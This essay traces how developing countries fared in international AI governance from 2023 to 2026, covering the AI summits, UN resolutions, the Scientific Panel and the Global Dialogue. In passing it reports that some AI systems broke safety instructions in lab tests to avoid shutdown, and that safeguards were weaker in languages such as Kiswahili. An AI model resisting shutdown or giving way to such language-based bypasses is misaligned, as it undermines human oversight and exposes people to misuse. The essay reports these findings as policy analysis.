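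Kenya had no established safety institute at the time and could not test frontier models on anything like Britain's scale, but it could contribute in other ways. In a joint exercise that the network published in 2025, members tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Kiswahili is a problem for Kenya and everyone else, and a group of English-speaking testers might have missed it.

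One member can hardly represent more than a hundred developing countries. Before the Paris summit, a youth network called Encode asked rich countries to help set up safety institutes in poorer ones, beginning with a study of the obstacles. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues) gave three possible reasons why developing countries had been missing from the summits: they were not invited, they lacked the staff and money to contribute, or the agenda did not reflect their concerns. India's summit partly addressed invitations and the agenda, but did less to provide the staff and money a government needs before it can test a model.

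India announced its own safety institute in January 2025 but was not a founding member of the network. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

### The International AI Safety Report

Developing countries have had a steadier role in the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise Yoshua Bengio and the other writers. They included all ten developing countries at Bletchley, as well as Mexico. For the first full edition, India nominated Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist in Madras, and Rwanda nominated Crystal Rugege, who ran a national centre for AI policy. The nominees commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. This helps protect the report from political editing, but it also limits what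 nominees can secure for their governments.

In the first full edition, published in January 2025, Bengio and colleagues treated inequality between countries as a risk in itself. They wrote that a few Western countries and China did most of the research on AI, and that the rest of the world could become more dependent on them. Poor access to compute was one of the main causes. Although the report was mainly about safety, this was close to what the G77 had been saying about technological monopolies.

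The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published shortly before the New Delhi summit, has a narrower scope. It concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities and no longer treats the research divide as a separate risk. It still describes very unequal use of AI, with more than half the population using it in some countries but probably less than 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It also notes that open-weight models particularly benefit people with few resources but are harder to make safe.

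The report and the summits have therefore moved in opposite directions. Governments in New Delhi discussed access and left out catastrophic risk, while the scientists they had appointed focused on frontier risk and cut back what they wrote about access. Neither group addressed how to get more access without making misuse easier, a problem many developing countries face. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, found that AI governance still had no systematic way to both spread AI fairly and manage its risks.

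### Why the agenda changed

American policy after Donald Trump took office in January 2025 explains part of the change in the summits' agenda, but the change began earlier. While Joe Biden was still president, the Seoul summit put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, and France chose a wider agenda for its own summit.

American influence is much easier to see in New Delhi. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a worldwide compact on AI. Mohan (2025), in *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*, reported that he wanted effective human oversight and a strict ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He also complained that technology was becoming concentrated in a few hands. The United States boycotted the meeting, and the other leaders adopted a declaration that linked AI to development and capacity-building,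 according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

Three months later Modi hosted his own summit. The United States signed the declaration, which contains no call for human oversight or a ban and no criticism of concentration. The most likely reason India left these out is that it wanted the United States to sign, though it may have had others. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that the United States may be open to voluntary cooperation, even though it rejects binding international rules.

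This pattern continued in September 2026, when G20 ministers met in North Carolina. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reported that, according to the US commerce secretary, all members endorsed American guidelines that advise against new regulatory bodies for AI. The G20 includes Brazil and India, so some large developing countries have accepted light regulation when the United States asked for it.

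Commercial interests also favoured the change, since AI companies gain much more from a summit on spreading their products than from one on the products' dangers. In New Delhi, governments and companies could agree on "diffusion" without settling whether a country would own its AI or rent it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* contrasts the UN advisory body, which wants shared benefits for the sake of development, with Trump administration officials, who want American AI in emerging markets to counter US adversaries' influence there. Both can support a declaration about access.

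Some critics think developing countries are getting a poor bargain. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) argue in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* that these countries still offer their resources, land and populations to help others expand AI. The two authors cite Pax Silica as the clearest example. India joined this American-led alliance on the supply of chips and minerals during the summit.

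Relying on a foreign supplier can also go wrong without ill intent. Chatham House gives the example of Babylon, a British digital health company that Rwanda's government had chosen in 2020 to provide much of the country's primary care. Babylon's financial trouble in 2023 disrupted basic services for many Rwandans.

The hosts' own aims are probably the main reason the summits' agendas changed. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France wanted public-interest AI and investment, and India wanted to speak for developing countries while building an industry. In India's case, this explanation is compatible with developing countries' influence, because India belongs to the G77 and its aims overlapped with the group's earlier demands. But India also has the interests of a large country with its own AI companies, and it can use a summit to win data centres and customers in a way that Malawi can't.

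It is therefore fair to say that a developing country changed the summits' agenda, but it is much harder to show that the speeches of 2023 did. Access, affordability and skills were common themes long before New Delhi, and no summit declaration included the speeches' distinctive demands for preferential terms and an end to restrictions.

### More representative, and less about safety

By 2026 the summits were more representative than at the start. Low- and middle-income countries made up 36 per cent of the signatories at Bletchley and 46 per cent in New Delhi, and their number had quadrupled. One of them had set the agenda and chaired the working groups. Singh and colleagues think the precedent will be hard to reverse. But a government gives up almost nothing by signing a voluntary text, and a long list of signatures partly reflects how little the signatories had to agree to.

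The summits also lost their focus on safety. The Seoul thresholds had no successor in the Paris or New Delhi texts, and governments stopped describing the dangers they had named in 2023 and 2024. There was still some safety work in New Delhi. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, a writer for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, heard more about shared tools and global cooperation than expected, and was reminded of the first summit. The institutes and the scientific report also continued. But neither can commit governments to anything, and leaders who no longer discuss catastrophic risk together are less likely to act on the scientists' findings.

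I doubt the summits had to stop dealing with AI's dangers to give developing countries a larger place. The ministers in Seoul wrote the most detailed passages on loss of control in any of these texts, and in the same statement offered developing countries more on access than Bletchley had. Young people from Ghana, Kenya, Bangladesh and elsewhere, writing for Encode, wanted safety institutes as well as a fairer share of benefits. Developing countries gained their larger place just as the summits stopped dealing with dangers that would affect them too, and they got no binding promises of access in return.

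### Geneva and the Manchester Compact

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The stated aims therefore include safety again. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that Switzerland also wants to emphasise developing countries' participation. Small delegations may find it easier to attend because the summit will be back-to-back with a large UN technology meeting in Geneva, where many poorer states already have diplomats. The United Arab Emirates, a high-income member of the G77, will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

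Britain has meanwhile returned to the subject of controlling AI, through the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the group to seek a single set of global principles and standards for safe AI, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling.

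The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester, which is scheduled for 27 and 28 November 2027 according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

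The proposal addresses the fears that Mozambique and Ecuador expressed in 2023 better than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts. It offers much less on access. Burnham said he would open the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to other countries. That could help a government without its own testers, but he did not say which countries would get help or who would pay. None of the four guardrails covers compute, technology transfer or the cost of using AI.

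Choosing the G20 as the forum gives its large developing members and the African Union more say than they had in the small group that agreed on testing at Bletchley, but most other developing countries outside Africa have no seat. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes Burnham's aim as uniting rich countries around common standards, and quotes an insider who wants something like a "coalition of the willing". That resembles the "likeminded allies" of Britain's first plan in June 2023.

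The early accounts quote British officials and people in the AI industry, but no minister from a developing country. Modi's 2025 proposal is the nearest thing to a position from one of them. Like Burnham, Modi insisted on human oversight, and India could reasonably ask Britain to add his points about open-source technology and the concentration of power. Britain will also need the United States, whose guidelines against new regulatory bodies go to G20 leaders for adoption in December 2026. A compact that relies on existing institutes could avoid that objection, but one that obliges companies to open their models to outside inspectors would be harder for Washington to accept.

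## Which of the 2023 demands did the United Nations adopt?

UN member states have given developing countries an equal place in a yearly discussion of AI governance, and experts from those countries hold 17 of the 40 seats on a new scientific panel. Governments have also repeatedly endorsed capacity-building, mostly without deciding who would pay for it. They have not adopted the demands for preferential access to advanced technology, an end to restrictions, a new agency or a binding treaty.

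### Six texts

Six texts addressed the demands between December 2023 and August 2025. Two were advisory reports by the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which had 39 members from 33 countries. It published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its members included Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy; Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital-rights lawyer; and Yi Zeng, who had warned the Security Council about human extinction. Members served in a personal capacity and could not commit their governments.

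The General Assembly adopted the other four texts. The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265 (March 2024), and China led resolution 78/311 (July 2024). The Global Digital Compact followed in September 2024, and resolution 79/325 put part of it into effect in August 2025. All four passed without a vote. Consensus favours wording that no country objects to, because a large power can threaten to break the agreement over a sentence it dislikes.

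### A say in the rules

In May 2023 the G77 wanted developing countries to take an effective part in writing AI norms. By December it had gone further. In talks on the Pact for the Future, the broader agreement to which governments later attached the Compact, it called for "full and equal participation of all countries" in decisions on the international governance of AI. It also complained that it had not been given a chance to comment on the co-facilitators' September issues paper. Nobody had yet drafted the Compact, so the call for equal participation came early enough to affect it.

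The advisory body's final report recommended a scientific panel and a twice-yearly policy dialogue. In the Compact, governments agreed to create both but put off decisions about their size and powers. They made those decisions in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which cut the dialogue to one meeting a year of up to two days.

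| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts in a personal capacity, for three years; at most two of one nationality | All member states, with companies, academics and civil society taking part |
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share experience |
| Output | A yearly report, "non-prescriptive", and thematic briefs | A summary by the co-chairs |
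| Co-chairs | One from a developed and one from a developing country | One from a developed and one from a developing country |
| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Future | Open to review in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027 | Open to the same review; venues fixed only for 2026 and 2027 |

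Neither body can make a rule. The nearest thing to rule-making in the resolution is a task for the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, who must hold talks between governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities before the 2027 review. Developing countries therefore have an equal voice in a discussion about rules that legislators, companies and smaller clubs of states write elsewhere. When someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could offer the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table", she replied that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

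The Panel gives developing countries a more substantial role. Of its 40 members, 17 are from low- and middle-income countries, eight of them African, and another four are from high-income members of the G77. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, chairs it with Yoshua Bengio. Balaraman Ravindran, whom India had nominated to advise on the International AI Safety Report, is also a member. But Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal works at Princeton and Rita Orji of Nigeria works at a Canadian university, so the Panel may know less about working without compute than its members' nationalities suggest.

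### No military AI

The exclusion of military AI grew stricter as diplomats negotiated the resolution in the summer of 2025. The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), contained only a reminder that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. In the third revision, the drafters added that the resolution "does not touch" military development or use. By 17 July, in the fourth revision, they had extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and governments kept that wording. The drafts do not show who wanted the stricter limit. The American-led resolution of March 2024 had already covered only non-military systems.

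Weapons were a central worry for Brazil, Ghana and Ecuador in the Security Council in 2023, but the new bodies cannot take them up. The General Assembly discusses autonomous weapons separately, though this separation is awkward because AI has both civilian and military uses. Guterres told the first Dialogue that AI "does not respect that line" and that the same models and chips had moved into the battlefield (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

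The Panel has interpreted the limit fairly narrowly. It left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse, but it covered the danger that private groups might use AI to make biological weapons. Part of what Brazil had warned about therefore falls within the Panel's scope.

### Capacity-building and who pays for it

Governments adopted the demand for capacity-building more fully than any other. In the American-led resolution, they resolved to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides". The Chinese-led resolution was entirely about capacity-building. In the Compact, they supported partnerships to widen access to open models, open training data and compute. By August 2025 they had added the aim to "build capacity in high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries", which went beyond the general training the G77 had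 requested in May 2023.

The UN's response was weakest on funding. The G77's leaders had asked in Havana for "new, additional, and predictable resources". The advisory body proposed a global fund for AI, to "put a floor under the AI divide". In the Compact, governments asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took this proposal into account, but they did not create the fund. In resolution 79/325, they encouraged UN agencies to help "within their respective mandates and resources", which means without extra funding.

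The fund has made slow progress since then. The G77 welcomed Guterres's report on financing options in January 2026. In New Delhi the next month, Guterres gave a target of $3 billion. That is about a tenth of the data-centre and cloud investment that Malaysia alone approved in the first nine months of the year. In April the G77 pointed out that the fund was missing from the draft programme for the Dialogue. Donmez reported that Baerbock said in July that the fund would not be set up before the Assembly's next session began in September, and that it was too early to discuss figures. At the time of the Dialogue the fund had no capital, and the Panel's report still referred to it as a proposal.

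Even attendance depends on donations. In resolution 79/325, governments encouraged donors to pay for travel from developing countries, and in April the G77 asked about progress. The Panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, for the contributions that allowed it to work. Their money allowed scientists from Burkina Faso and Uganda to take part, but because the Panel relies on three governments and a foundation, it could lose much of its income in a single budget round.

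The G77 has adjusted its request. In July 2026 it used the Compact's wording and asked governments to put "innovative voluntary financing options" into operation. A voluntary fund can still do useful work, but contributors decide each year whether to pay, which is far from the predictable funding the leaders had wanted.

### Preferential access and an end to restrictions

The demand for preferential access disappeared from the UN's texts and then from the G77's own statements. The group's wording changed in stages:

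- September 2023: an international framework "should offer preferential access" to advanced technologies;
- December 2023: technology transfer "on favorable terms for developing countries";
- May 2026: technology transfer "on fair and equitable terms", and access that is "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory";
- July 2026: "fair access to data and digital infrastructure", with technology transfer but no terms.

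Each version is easier for a rich country to accept than the one before. Non-discriminatory access, for example, means only that a country gets the same terms as other buyers. In December 2023 the group had also rejected as "unacceptable" the caveats that drafters were attaching to technology transfer. Governments avoided that argument in resolution 79/325 by leaving out technology transfer. They referred instead to helping developing countries get "access to artificial intelligence applications", which are finished products.

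The word "preferential" has since reappeared in the Scientific Panel's first report, in which the Panel suggested that "preferential API access and compute credits" could help local developers. An API lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. This proposal is much narrower than what the leaders in Havana had in mind, since the developer would still depend on the supplier, but a company could offer it immediately, without waiting for 193 governments to agree.

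The demand for an end to restrictions had a little more success. The Chinese-led resolution called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which China could read as a criticism of American chip controls. The United States supported the resolution and kept the controls, so it evidently did not think the phrase required it to do anything. Resolution 79/325 does not mention restrictions.

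The G77 has continued to raise the issue of technology restrictions, but in milder terms. In April 2026 it wanted the Dialogue to consider how unilateral coercive measures affect developing countries' ability to benefit from AI. In May it said that measures restricting the flow of technology "must be carefully examined", whereas in Havana it had said that nobody should impose them. Its July statement, made with ministers present, did not mention such measures.

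The Panel accepted that national security would limit access to the most powerful models. But it argued that spreading compute and regional development more widely would reduce "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support" and open new markets for suppliers. The report appeared less than three weeks after the American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

### An agency and a treaty

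The UN has no equivalent of the International Agency for AI that Bangladesh proposed. The advisory body's interim report listed the functions that global governance would need, from scientific assessment to monitoring and accountability, but left open which institution should carry them out. In its final report, the body decided against recommending an agency for now and proposed a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. It thought governments might later need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies now coordinates the Panel's secretariat but has no authority over companies or states. The G77 did not ask for an agency in its 2026 statements.

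Governments have also not begun to negotiate a general treaty on AI of the kind Mozambique and Ecuador raised in the Security Council. The closest the G77 has come to calling for one was in May 2026, when it said in a passage on ethics that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks", but it did not propose a treaty. In the same statement, it asked for full respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", meaning a government's freedom to choose its own policies. Binding rules on AI would reduce that freedom, and the group did not discuss how to reconcile the two.

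Mozambique's idea of a treaty that would depend on credible evidence of existential risk has advanced in one indirect way. The Scientific Panel is now an obvious candidate to assess that evidence, because it reports to every member state and no single government controls its findings. But its reports must be "non-prescriptive", so it could describe the evidence while governments would have to decide on a treaty.

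### The Panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, three months after its first meeting. The report describes both of the concerns covered in this history, the danger of advanced AI and unequal access to it. A fuller report is due in 2027.

The scientists' warnings about danger went well beyond what any developing country had said at the UN since 2023. They found that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that some systems had broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. They warned that the gap between capabilities and the management of risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Bengio said in the press release from the United Nations (2026) that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic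 harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users. The report is a broad consensus, and no member had to agree with every point.

On access, the Panel's conclusions were close to the G77's. It argued that the divide is about the capacity to influence how AI develops as well as the ability to use it, and that most member states depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt". It repeated the advisory body's count of 118 countries outside the main discussions of AI governance. That count was out of date by the following week, when delegations from more than 160 countries met in Geneva.

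The most useful parts for developing countries are those that connect AI risk with access to AI. The Panel considered the Global South especially vulnerable to misuse because it has fewer means of limiting the damage. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little text online. For example, machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about intravenous insecticides. A patient who received that message from a hospital would have suffered from both poor access to AI and an AI accident.

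The Panel also acknowledged that open-weight models let a country keep its data at home but are hard to protect against misuse. Its proposed remedies included better tests before release, safety institutes in more countries and regions, and tests for local risks, such as mobile-money fraud in East Africa. The Panel did not say at what level of danger a developer should stop publishing weights. But it did discuss wider access and misuse together, which governments at the New Delhi summit had not done.

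### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis published by EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. By either count, the Dialogue was far broader than any AI summit.

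Guterres and Baerbock spoke at the opening. Uruguay delivered the G77's statement. The European Union, Australia, Japan and Türkiye also gave statements, as did a group of states set up by China and Zambia to promote AI capacity-building. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on AI divides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). On the second day, participants discussed safe, secure and trustworthy AI for nearly three hours.

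Governments decided nothing, as the mandate intended. The co-chairs issued a summary, and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access;
- the persistence of divides in computing power, data and skills, and the need for investment;
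- human rights, above all the protection of children;
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to meet.

The four points do not include control of advanced AI, although the Panel had presented it as a serious unsolved problem days earlier. The co-chairs did reflect the demand for a greater role in shaping AI, recording calls to move beyond access towards the capacity to develop and govern it. But the four points don't commit anyone to paying for that capacity. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

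In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers received during the preparations, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). These governments included rich ones, so the ranking doesn't directly measure what developing countries wanted, but it does fit their statements. It also suggests that scientists, companies and campaigners push for attention to safety at the UN more than states do.

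### What the G77 now says about danger

The G77 said more about risk in its 2026 statements than in its May 2023 statement, but no more about the dangers that Mozambique and Ecuador described.

| Statement | Dangers named | Safeguards wanted | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A wider digital divide | Possible norms and standards for AI in development | Not mentioned |
| January 2026 | Wider technological divides | Fair governance frameworks; reliable and explainable AI | Not mentioned |
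| May 2026 | Bias, surveillance, manipulation, exclusion, loss of languages | More than voluntary measures; risk analysis by each country | Not mentioned |
| July 2026 | Concentration of AI, inequality, bias | Transparency, accountability, human oversight | Not mentioned |

The group's January 2026 statement was close to the 2023 one. The group asked for finance, capacity-building and technology transfer, and the danger it mentioned was mainly that of falling further behind. Its position changed markedly in the statement of 8 May 2026, where it warned of "profound risks", a phrase Bangladesh had been almost alone in using three years earlier, and named particular abuses. It listed harms that people were already suffering, but not biological weapons, cyberattacks or systems that nobody can stop.

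In July the G77 said that the Panel's report confirmed "many of the concerns consistently raised by developing countries". It cited the findings on concentrated computing power and unequal capacity, but not those on control. It said, "Artificial intelligence is, first and foremost, a development issue." In its one paragraph on safety, it called human oversight essential and added that countries would need practical support to put such principles into effect.

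That selection is better evidence of the group's priorities than its silence in 2023, when most governments had little official science to draw on. This time they had a UN report with a clear warning, but they left out the warning and used the other half of the report. Even so, the statement represents what 134 members could agree on, and individual members may be more worried than the group. Uruguay's own statement, for example, called for AI grounded in human rights law, but EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statement that Uruguay read for the G77.

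The request for support also bears on safety, because a regulator with no engineers cannot oversee a frontier model, whatever principles its government has endorsed. If the G77 asked for money to train people to test such models, the request would cover both capacity-building and safety. The Panel has already suggested something like this, but the four priorities the G77 set out in July do not mention testing.

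### American opposition

The United States let resolution 79/325, which created the Panel and the Dialogue, pass without a vote in August 2025, but later opposed both bodies. When the General Assembly met to appoint the Panel's members in February 2026, the American delegate called the two bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and demanded a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Inquirer reported that Lovelace, of the American mission, said her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and objected that the selection had not been transparent. Guterres answered that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

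The United Nations approved a 40-member scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay, a middle-income member of the G77, voted against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia, China and many developing countries, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Uruguay, speaking for the G77, regretted that a vote had been called. China urged the new Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue".

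The American objection about authority is hard to reconcile with the Panel's powers, since the Panel cannot inspect or license anything and its reports are not allowed to recommend policy. The objection makes more sense as a worry about where such bodies might lead. It mostly hurts developing countries, because the United States has the most influence over chips and frontier companies and is unlikely to pay into a UN fund that it sees as part of the overreach. Two American scientists remained on the Panel after the vote.

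### Criticism from developing countries' civil society

Some of the sharpest complaints are about dependence on foreign AI. Before the Dialogue, Third World Network, a campaign group based in Malaysia, pointed out that American language models received about 93 per cent of visits to the major platforms in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6 per cent. The South Centre, a Geneva research body that belongs to developing countries' governments, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries might come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data. Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries, which Third World Network identified as the GDJF and the GSA, were also active before the Dialogue.

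Civil society groups at the Dialogue wanted firmer limits than the G77 did. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, they asked the co-chairs to put red lines in the summary, including bans on mass biometric surveillance, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats. None of these bans is among the co-chairs' four areas of convergence. The ban on lethal force would probably have been outside the mandate anyway.

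Campaigners also objected to the AI for Good Global Commission, which the General Assembly did not create. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, the head of the American company Salesforce and the head of ITU launched it in early July. Its roughly 44 members include leaders of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but nobody from civil society. Stokel-Walker reported that Sonia Livingstone, a British member of the Scientific Panel, signed an open letter against the omission. She argued that local organisations are often the first to hear from people whom AI has harmed. However, a president who wants cheaper chips may get further with the head of Nvidia than with 160 delegations. The commission's promises will be voluntary, and no parliament or assembly can enforce them.

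### How much of this was the developing countries' doing?

Of the 2023 demands, equal participation best fits the timing of what the UN did. The G77 asked for it in December 2023, months before the first draft of the Compact, and governments later gave both new bodies, the panel and the dialogue, a co-chair from a developing country. But the UN has long paired developed and developing countries, and Sweden had led the Compact process with Rwanda, then with Zambia when governments negotiated the text. The idea for the two bodies came from Guterres and his advisers, not from the G77.

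A smaller request, about meeting schedules, is easier to trace. In January 2023 the G77 complained that small delegations could not cover long series of meetings. In April 2026 it thanked the co-chairs of the Dialogue for trying not to hold sessions at the same time. Few rich countries would have needed that arrangement, so the G77 is its most likely source.

Participants' accounts suggest a trade. When the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, Iraq, speaking for the G77, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not compromised on capacity-building and participation. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, was pleased and stressed the Panel's scientific independence. Both speeches are in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq's admission is believable because negotiators do not usually publicize their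 concessions. It also fits the resolution, which includes capacity-building and participation but not technology transfer or an end to restrictions.

Competition between the United States and China is a strong alternative explanation for the emphasis on capacity-building. In 2024 each led a resolution within four months of the other, and each wanted many co-sponsors. Developing countries are the majority of the Assembly, so promising to close the AI divide was the natural way to attract them. Each power also backed the other's text, so neither looked opposed to development.

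The rivalry between the US and China has since moved partly outside the UN. Ten new partners joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on chips and minerals, at its summit in late June 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). They included El Salvador, which co-chaired the Dialogue less than two weeks later, and Costa Rica, which had led the negotiation of resolution 79/325 with Spain. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in a Brookings discussion thought many of Pax Silica's signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models, and that China had so far helped other countries more through open models than through diplomatic promises.

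This competition between the United States and China partly reflects developing countries' influence, because the two powers would have had no reason to compete for their votes if those countries had wanted nothing. But it also affects which demands succeed. China had its own dispute with the United States over export controls, and the resolution it led included a mild phrase against discrimination. Both powers could support capacity-building without giving up much. Preferential access would have required the owners of advanced technology, including Chinese companies, to sell on terms less favorable to themselves, and neither power put it in its resolution.
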